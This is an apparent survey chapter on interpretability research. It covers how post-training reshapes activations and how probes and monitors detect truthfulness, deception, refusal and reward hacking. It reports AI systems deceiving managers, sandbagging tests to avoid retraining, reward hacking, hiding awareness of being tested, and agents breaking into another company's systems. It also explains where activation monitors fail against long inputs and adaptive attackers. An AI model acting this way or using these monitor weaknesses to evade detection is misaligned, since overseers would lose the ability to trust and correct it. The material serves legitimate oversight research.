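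These correlations are less precise than they look. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels, so the maps may agree on many cells only because both had low values there. Patching activations between the models is more informative. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. The tuned model can evidently still use facts in their old form, but also represents them in a form the base model often can't use.

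For truthfulness, each direction was computed from five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. The steering score is the change in the answer as a fraction of the largest possible change, where 1 is a complete reversal.

| Statements tested in the instruct model | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
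| Cities | 94.65% | 95.91% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.18% | 98.94% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.73% | 92.18% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Chemical elements | 96.18% | 95.13% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Assorted facts | 82.47% | 80.86% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked as well as the instruct model's own, which is strong evidence that the two models share a usable direction. That direction may be narrower than "truthfulness" suggests, because the researchers took it from the last token of a prompt with four solved examples, where the model is about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE". A direction that only selected between those two words would also pass both tests.

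Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues tried to stop the instruct model from refusing harmful requests by erasing a direction, and to make it refuse harmless ones by adding it:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after erasing | Harmless requests refused after adding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
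| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The researchers conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but the base model's direction was poor to begin with. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and erasing the direction lowered this only to 17%. The difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests may therefore reflect the topic of the requests more than any tendency to refuse. The researchers also chose the layer and token that worked best for each model, so the two directions may come from different places in the network. The base direction did work in at least one case, since adding it to the Tulu model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

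In the table, the refusal direction from the Tulu model made Meta's instruct model refuse almost every harmless request, even though neither model descends from the other. Two separate rounds of post-training are unlikely to produce such similar directions by chance. Either the base model already constrains where refusal develops, or the two sets of training examples were very similar.

### Features that appear only in the chat model

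A difference of means can only find a distinction that the researcher thought to test. Model diffing, the study of how fine-tuning changes a model's internals, also includes methods that search for differences without such a list. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used a crosscoder, which describes the activations of two models with one learned dictionary of features. For a text $x$ it reconstructs

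$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}} .$$

Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j(x)$ for both models, and most features have zero strength on any given text. Each model has its own direction $d_j$ for the feature and its own constant vector $b$. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is nearly zero and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ is long, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

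The original crosscoder often makes a feature look new to the chat model when the base model already had it, because it penalizes the lengths of the directions. If a feature is always active at strength 1 and contributes an amount $a$ to a model's activation, training sets its length $d$ to minimize $(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$. The solution is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature that contributes 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets lengths of 2.5 and 0, so it wrongly appears to be absent from the base model. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model.

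Minder and colleagues tested for both errors in Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the 3,176 "chat-only" features from the original method were not specific to the chat model. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and has no penalty on length. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test. Some responded to particular reasons for refusing, and one responded to false statements by the user. Another responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?"

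To test whether such features matter, the researchers added them to the base model's activations at layer 13 and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over nine tokens near the start of the reply, adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the marker tokens of the chat template. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half, which fits the finding by Waldis and colleagues that tuning mainly affects the output side.

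This is good evidence that post-training changes more than the choice of words in the last layers, since the features are in the middle of the network. It is weaker evidence that the chat model has new concepts because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and recommends treating apparently new features as hypotheses. In the two-dimensional example, the direction for harmful requests turned from (1, 0) to (1, 4), though both models distinguished the same requests. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did.

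Fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves a much clearer trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models tuned on material such as false facts or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Translating these averages into words often revealed the training topic. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

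This is compatible with the BERT result from Merchant and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning changed activations much less on text unlike the training data. A small constant shift hardly affects the similarities between tokens, but averaging over thousands of texts makes it easy to detect. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly tuned models, which are common in safety research, may be poor stand-ins for chat models.

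### Preference training

To analyse direct preference optimization, *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from a simple identity about one comparison between a better and a worse reply. For a prompt $x$ and two candidates for the next token, $y^+$ and $y^-$,

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = h(x)^{\top}(e_{y^+} - e_{y^-}),$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, $h(x)$ is the final activation, and $e_{y^+}$ and $e_{y^-}$ are the two tokens' rows in the word-prediction matrix. Training on this pair pushes $h(x)$ along a single line, exactly as in the two-label BERT classifier. *MetaSteer* goes on to approximate the whole effect of this training as one fixed vector added to the final activation.

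The identity is exact, but the approximation is a much stronger claim, because two 200-token replies differ at many positions and in many pairs of words, and each pair has its own line. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six training methods on three kinds of model, using linear probes, crosscoders and related tools, and found that the outcome also depends on the method. Direct preference optimization often rotated or weakened features and made preferences harder to decode. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, tended to make preferences easier to decode, while PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, left the activations largely unchanged. The effects also varied between models, so a result about "preference training" in one chat model may not hold for another.

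### Learning to reason

Models trained to reason at length often stop, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the origin of this backtracking in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They ran the base model over the reasoning model's texts and computed a difference of means from the tokens 8 to 13 places before each change of approach.

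Ward and colleagues found that adding a direction from the base model's activations to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, about as much as adding a direction from its own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction did more than raise the probability of the word "Wait". Ward and colleagues conclude that training gave an existing direction a new use. Their evidence comes from one model. The direction was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, so it can be only part of the mechanism.

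Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested directly whether a push to the base model is enough. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's texts into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result, and trained one steering vector per type in the base model. The base model then wrote the solutions while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activation determined which vector to add. Three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B had these accuracies on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

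| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill | imitation of a stronger model | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Across three sets of problems, steering closed an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning, and about 11% for the five trained by imitation. For two of the reinforcement-learning models, replacing the steering vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation gives it new ones.

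The first half of this conclusion is well supported for mathematics, although the base model had a good deal of help. The reasoning model chose when to steer, and the researchers had trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens. The second half is based on the vectors' failure, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that better vectors might have succeeded.

Ward's experiment supports the second half, however, because it used one of the same pairs of models. In Venhoff's tests, steering the base Llama closed almost none of the gap to its imitation-trained version and lowered accuracy on two of the three sets of problems. Ward and colleagues had found that this base model contains a direction related to backtracking but does not respond to it. A probe would detect that direction in both models, and it would appear largely preserved when compared by cosine similarity.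 Only the intervention shows that the imitation-trained model has acquired a response that the base model lacks.

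## Reading a chat model's truthfulness, deception and refusal from its activations

Most labels in the probing studies so far describe a text. If a probe tags "sold" as a noun, a linguist can look at the sentence and correct it. The label "deceptive" describes what a model is doing when it writes a reply, so two identical replies can deserve different labels. To train a probe for deception, a researcher needs information about the model that can't be determined from the reply alone.

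### One false sentence in three conversations

The sentence "Whales are fish" could appear in three different conversations with a chat model. In the first, a user writes it and asks whether it is true. In the second, a user asks the model to speak as a sailor from 1700, and the model writes the sentence in that role. In the third, the model is taking a biology test after reading that its developers will retrain any model that scores well. It writes the sentence to keep its score down, although it calls whales mammals everywhere else.

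| | Model reads the sentence | Model plays a role | Model misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote the sentence | the user | the model | the model |
| Is the sentence false? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the model trying to create a false belief? | no | no | yes, about its knowledge of biology |

Suppose that the activation at the end of the sentence is

$$h = f\,t + m\,d ,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the sentence is false, $m$ is 1 if the model writes it to mislead, and $t$ and $d$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. A researcher trains a probe on true and false sentences that the model only reads. In that data $m$ is always 0, so the labels don't determine the probe's weight along $d$, and the usual penalty on large weights sets it to zero. The probe then measures $f$ and gives the same score in all three conversations. As a deception detector it would raise two false alarms. It would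 also miss a misleading statement that is literally true, such as "All the tests I ran passed" from a model that skipped the hard ones.

This example assumes that falsehood lies along the same direction no matter who writes the sentence. If it doesn't, the probe may not detect the third case.

### Deciding which replies are deceptive

Researchers usually infer a model's "belief" from the answer it gives under neutral conditions. If the model gives a different answer under pressure, they label that answer a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this method doesn't identify strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

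Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be exploiting its owner's beliefs, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter can test this by having the owner act sceptical and seeing whether the dog persists. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not represent what Alice will believe.

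Role-play can also make it hard to label a reply as honest or deceptive. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent hiding a possible security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the facility was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own posture and gaze. The reply counts as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was trying to fool anyone. When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

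A prompt may also change the belief itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a competing model, and then found Gemini very hard to talk out of this claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Gemini's reply "I am Qwen" contradicts its answer under neutral conditions, but it may be honest in that conversation.

In another test, a user asked Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, demanded a single-letter answer, and added that the correct answer would help build a biological weapon. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A rule that only compares the chosen letter with the correct one would label this a lie, even though Gemma told the user what it was doing.

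The clearest labels for deception come from reasoning in which a model states its intent to deceive. But if every deceptive example contains such a statement, a probe can succeed by detecting talk about deception. The examples would also leave out deception that the written reasoning doesn't reveal, which is where a probe would be most useful.

These problems mean that a high score on such data may partly measure how well a probe detects role-play or obedience, though they don't establish that deception probes fail.

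### Truth probes and the first objections

In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find truth in a model's activations without any labels. They turned each question into a pair of statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no", and trained a probe $p$ to minimize

$$\big(p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2 .$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, because exactly one answer is right. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to both answers every time.

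Truth satisfies both requirements, but so does any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Suppose that each prompt mentions which answer a character called Alice prefers. A probe that outputs 1 for Alice's answer and 0 for the other has a loss of zero, however often Alice is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and showed that the method could recover a character's opinion instead of the truth.

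Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labelled statements and found that the activations for true and false statements differ roughly along a single direction. A probe built from the difference between the two groups' mean activations transfers between some factual topics. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that truth probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. For example, a probe that detects only the association between "Paris" and "France" will also classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

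*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that this objection depends on the layer. It measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. The early-layer probes had apparently learned something about the statement without its "not".

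*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B also work on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on several topics. The later work therefore weakens the objection about negation, at least for middle layers and factual statements.

### Other tasks and other speakers

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes often failed to transfer from one task to another. When the researchers limited the probes to a few coordinates of the activation, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones.

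Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results with Llama 3.3 70B in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five types, including facts about the world, facts about fictional worlds and logical inferences. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others but scored only about 0.55 on two sets of lies.

For one set, the researchers asked the model science questions, then repeated each question with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the new answer a sycophantic lie. Here too, the model's beliefs may have changed, since a model that reads an expert's opinion might honestly revise its answer. In that case, a truth probe that doesn't react to the switch could be right.

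In the other set, the prompt asks the model to speak as a dishonest person, and the researchers label the *true* statements as lies because they break this instruction. A probe that detected literal truth perfectly would get every pair backwards and score 0, while one that detected obedience to the prompt perfectly would score 1. The probes scored near 0.55, which suggests that they detected neither consistently.

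A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. A direction that covers every case therefore exists, but the researchers needed examples of each kind of lie to find it. They also found that the similarity between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly if it takes the test data into account. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ and a test set with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the measure is

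$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two probes can use different coordinates and still rank the statements in the same way, so different coordinates are weak evidence of different notions of truth. However, the measure can't predict transfer to a new kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe trained on that kind.

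Post-training made probes trained on four of the other types of truth worse at detecting sycophantic lies. The probes scored 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version.

Ying and colleagues also steered Llama 8B along these directions to test whether the model uses them. Steering along directions specific to one type of truth raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered the relative log-probability by 0.07. Information that a probe can decode across many topics may therefore have little influence on the model's answers.

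In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin. They applied truth probes to statements that are now known to be false but that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that an invisible "aether" transmits light. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

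For comparison, they trained a model with emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning on harmful material makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They measured this model's false statements on topics such as the denial of historical atrocities.

| Training | Shift in truth score | Stands by the claim when challenged | Uses the claim in later reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
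| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on answers written in character, the model took on the character's identity in 98.4% of its replies to questions about itself, but its truth scores hardly changed. A truth probe would therefore probably still classify "Whales are fish" as false when the model plays the sailor. The first two rows are comparable and show that a modest change in the probe's score can accompany a large change in behavior. The last row uses different statements, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. The main measurements used statements in the user's turn, but Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with statements in the model's own turn.

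### Probes trained on deceptive replies

Training a probe on a model's own lies avoids some of these problems. The best-known attempt is by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who worked with Llama 3.3 70B. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) describes their training data as paired instructions to be honest or deceptive, along with role-played scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, including a trading bot that hides from its manager that it acted on an illegal tip, and a model that deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

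The probes separated deceptive from honest replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. They detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies at a threshold that produced false alarms in 1% of ordinary chats. Those chats had nothing to do with deception, so the probes might flag honest replies about insider trading more often. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes too unreliable to serve as a defence on their own.

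Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are lies. At that rate, a probe that catches 95 of them will also flag about 999 honest replies, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. A probe with a good AUROC may catch far fewer lies at the same false-alarm rate. *Social Priors* (2026) tested a truth direction in 15 versions of Qwen3-32B and found a median AUROC of 0.96, but the direction caught only half the cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 76% at a rate of 5%.

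In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) repeated the transfer test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe only on role-played deception and applied it to three other sets. They also tried restricting the probe to certain principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. In one version, they chose the components that worked best on labelled examples from the new set. In another, they gave a language model examples for each component and used it to predict which contrasts were likely to generalize.

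| Test (AUROC) | All dimensions | Components chosen by a language model | Components chosen with test labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting on the illegal trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the third set, in which the bot confirms its false account of the trade, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874. The results in the right-hand column show that the activations contain a direction that separates honest from deceptive replies in the new setting. Labels from role-play don't single out that direction, so a probe trained on them can rely on features of the role-played scenarios instead. The method behind the right-hand column can't be used as a detector in practice, because it requires labelled examples, and nobody has those for a kind of deception that hasn't appeared yet.

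Mahadik and Skapars looked for better probe directions before using any examples of lies. They recorded activations while Llama 3.2 3B answered questions in roles such as spin doctor and whistleblower. Restricting probes to the main directions along which activations differed between roles improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, though it sometimes hurt performance on the dataset the probe was trained on.

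Deception probes may transfer between models. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen and applied it to Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two other families of small models. Because these models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, the paper represented each activation by its cosine similarities to the same model's activations on 48 reference texts. Transfer between families was more fragile when the paper controlled for prompt length. All the lies followed instructions to lie, so the probe may detect the instruction as much as the lie.

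### What activations add to the text

The natural baseline for an activation-based monitor is one that reads only the conversation, because it needs no access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the two in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, using four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged simple statements after a system prompt told it either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if it was wrong under the deceptive prompt and the model answered correctly under the truthful one.

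Probes given only the words of the question and reply scored from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. Averaged over the models, probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no activations, 0.92 with 100 conversations and activations from one late layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and activations from that layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

This comparison favours activations in two ways. First, the text probe received compressed word counts, so it was much weaker than a language model that can read the conversation and use facts such as whales being mammals. Second, the text probe didn't receive the system prompt, while the activations at the reply can contain information from it, including the instruction to deceive. Part of the activations' advantage may therefore come from an instruction that a monitor with the full conversation could read. Goyal and colleagues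 cite earlier work in which probes only slightly outperformed monitors without access to activations.

The results on new kinds of lies support this doubt. Probes using all the data and layers had an average AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies but only 0.67 on others. In one new test, probes had to detect whether a model had deliberately chosen a wrong answer because the user seemed dangerous. Probes on Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. On this kind of lie, probes did best with just the probabilities of the words in the reply, and adding activations made them slightly worse. Training on more conversations tended to make probes transfer less well to new kinds of lies, probably because it fitted them more closely to instructed lies.

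### Evidence that a model represents more than it answers

Deception probes are useful only if a model's activations contain information that its replies don't reveal. Two studies from 2026 seem to show this outside deception, but neither is strong evidence.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, asked Llama models to find rhetorical parallels in Latin sermons by ranking candidate phrases. In such a parallel, one phrase mirrors the structure of another. On a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, a probe on Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.93, while the model's own ranking scored 0.18. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, prompted in the same way, scored about 0.90.

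Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and ranking the candidates by distance alone scored 0.98. The researchers took the activations from whole sermons, where neighbouring phrases share context, but shuffled the candidates in the prompt to remove clues about position. The probe could therefore use positional clues that were missing from the prompt. In a second task, matching stories with the same moral, the probe and the prompted Llama models both scored about 0.35. The gap on the sermons is thus poor evidence that Llama represents rhetorical parallels internally but cannot identify them when prompted. The probe results on "John promised Mary to leave" in Qwen3-14B are more convincing, because they also held for verbs that were not in the probe's training data.

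*A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) found directions for six emotions in Llama and Gemma chat models. Directions from one dataset worked nearly as well on others. But the models were much worse at reasoning about a person's feelings in complex scenarios than one might expect from the shared directions.

The reasoning task was harder than the test of a direction. Testing a direction involved choosing which of two texts expressed an emotion more strongly, so guessing gives 50%. The reasoning task offered six possible emotions and often involved mixed feelings or several points of view. A model could represent "anger" reliably and still lack the information to work out who is angry in a complicated story.

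Their probes' accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt. On Twitter posts, a probe on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B identified the emotion with 54% accuracy when the prompt contained only the post. Adding an instruction to identify the emotion raised this to 79%, but a longer version of the same instruction gave only 56%. The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, so the higher score may partly reflect the answer the model was about to generate.

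### Harmful requests and refusals

Most chat models nearly always refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the difference between mean activations on the two sets of requests combines whatever represents harm with whatever leads to refusal.

To separate harm from refusal, a researcher needs harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Comparing the harmful requests it refuses with the harmful requests it accepts isolates refusal. Comparing the harmful requests it accepts with the harmless requests it accepts isolates harm.

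Zhao, Huang and colleagues had located harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. Using such mismatched cases, they also found a separate direction for each. Steering supports the distinction, since adding the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, whereas adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of harm. This is compatible with an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues, which Yoo and Skapars cite, that a single direction can control refusal, because a model can represent harm along another direction.

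A user who gets around a model's refusals may suppress the refusal direction but leave the harmfulness direction intact, so a monitor that probes for harmfulness could still detect the request.

### What developers use

The best-documented probes in a deployed model detect harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. That work informed probes that now run in versions of Gemini open to users. People can check whether a message is labelled correctly by reading it, so these probes avoid the hardest part of detecting deception.

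They still had trouble with changed conditions, especially long inputs. A simple probe gives every token a score and takes the average. If 20 tokens of an attack score 5 and the other 9,980 tokens score −1, the average is −0.99 and the attack goes unnoticed. The researchers' new design, MultiMax, takes the highest token score instead:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; v_k^{\top} y_j ,$$

where $y_j$ is the processed activation of token $j$ and each of the $H$ vectors $v_k$ looks for a different pattern. The length of the rest of the text no longer dilutes the signal.

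The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompts, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues then combined the two, using the probe for the clear cases and Gemini for the 8% where the probe was uncertain. This gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. They also report that their methods did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

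According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the first layer of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. A model then reviews the behaviour, an agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond at the end. This arrangement makes sense for a detector that takes little compute but raises many false alarms, because the later stages can examine what the probes flag.

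Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its replies.

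Deception monitoring needs this kind of direct evidence, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward a true description, so a description could contain a plausible error and still allow a good reconstruction. The researchers therefore checked their main cases with independent methods.

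Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, studied reward hacking in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). A model reward hacks when it meets a task's scoring criteria without doing the task as intended. The researchers found a direction for this behavior in the activations of open models by comparing simple examples of code. Their probes caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed.

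To interpret the direction, they looked for web texts that activated it strongly. One described computer makers who design their machines to do well on speed tests. This supports the idea that the direction concerns cheating, but it also raises the problem of the three conversations again, because a direction that responds to text *about* cheating may also respond when a model reads about a shortcut and doesn't take it.

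Outside researchers can run such tests only on models whose weights are public, unless a developer gives them access. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Tests on Llama or Qwen can show how a method fails, but they can't establish its error rate on a closed model. Even among the four open models in the lie-detection study, access to activations raised the AUROC by 0.21 for one and by only 0.08 for another.
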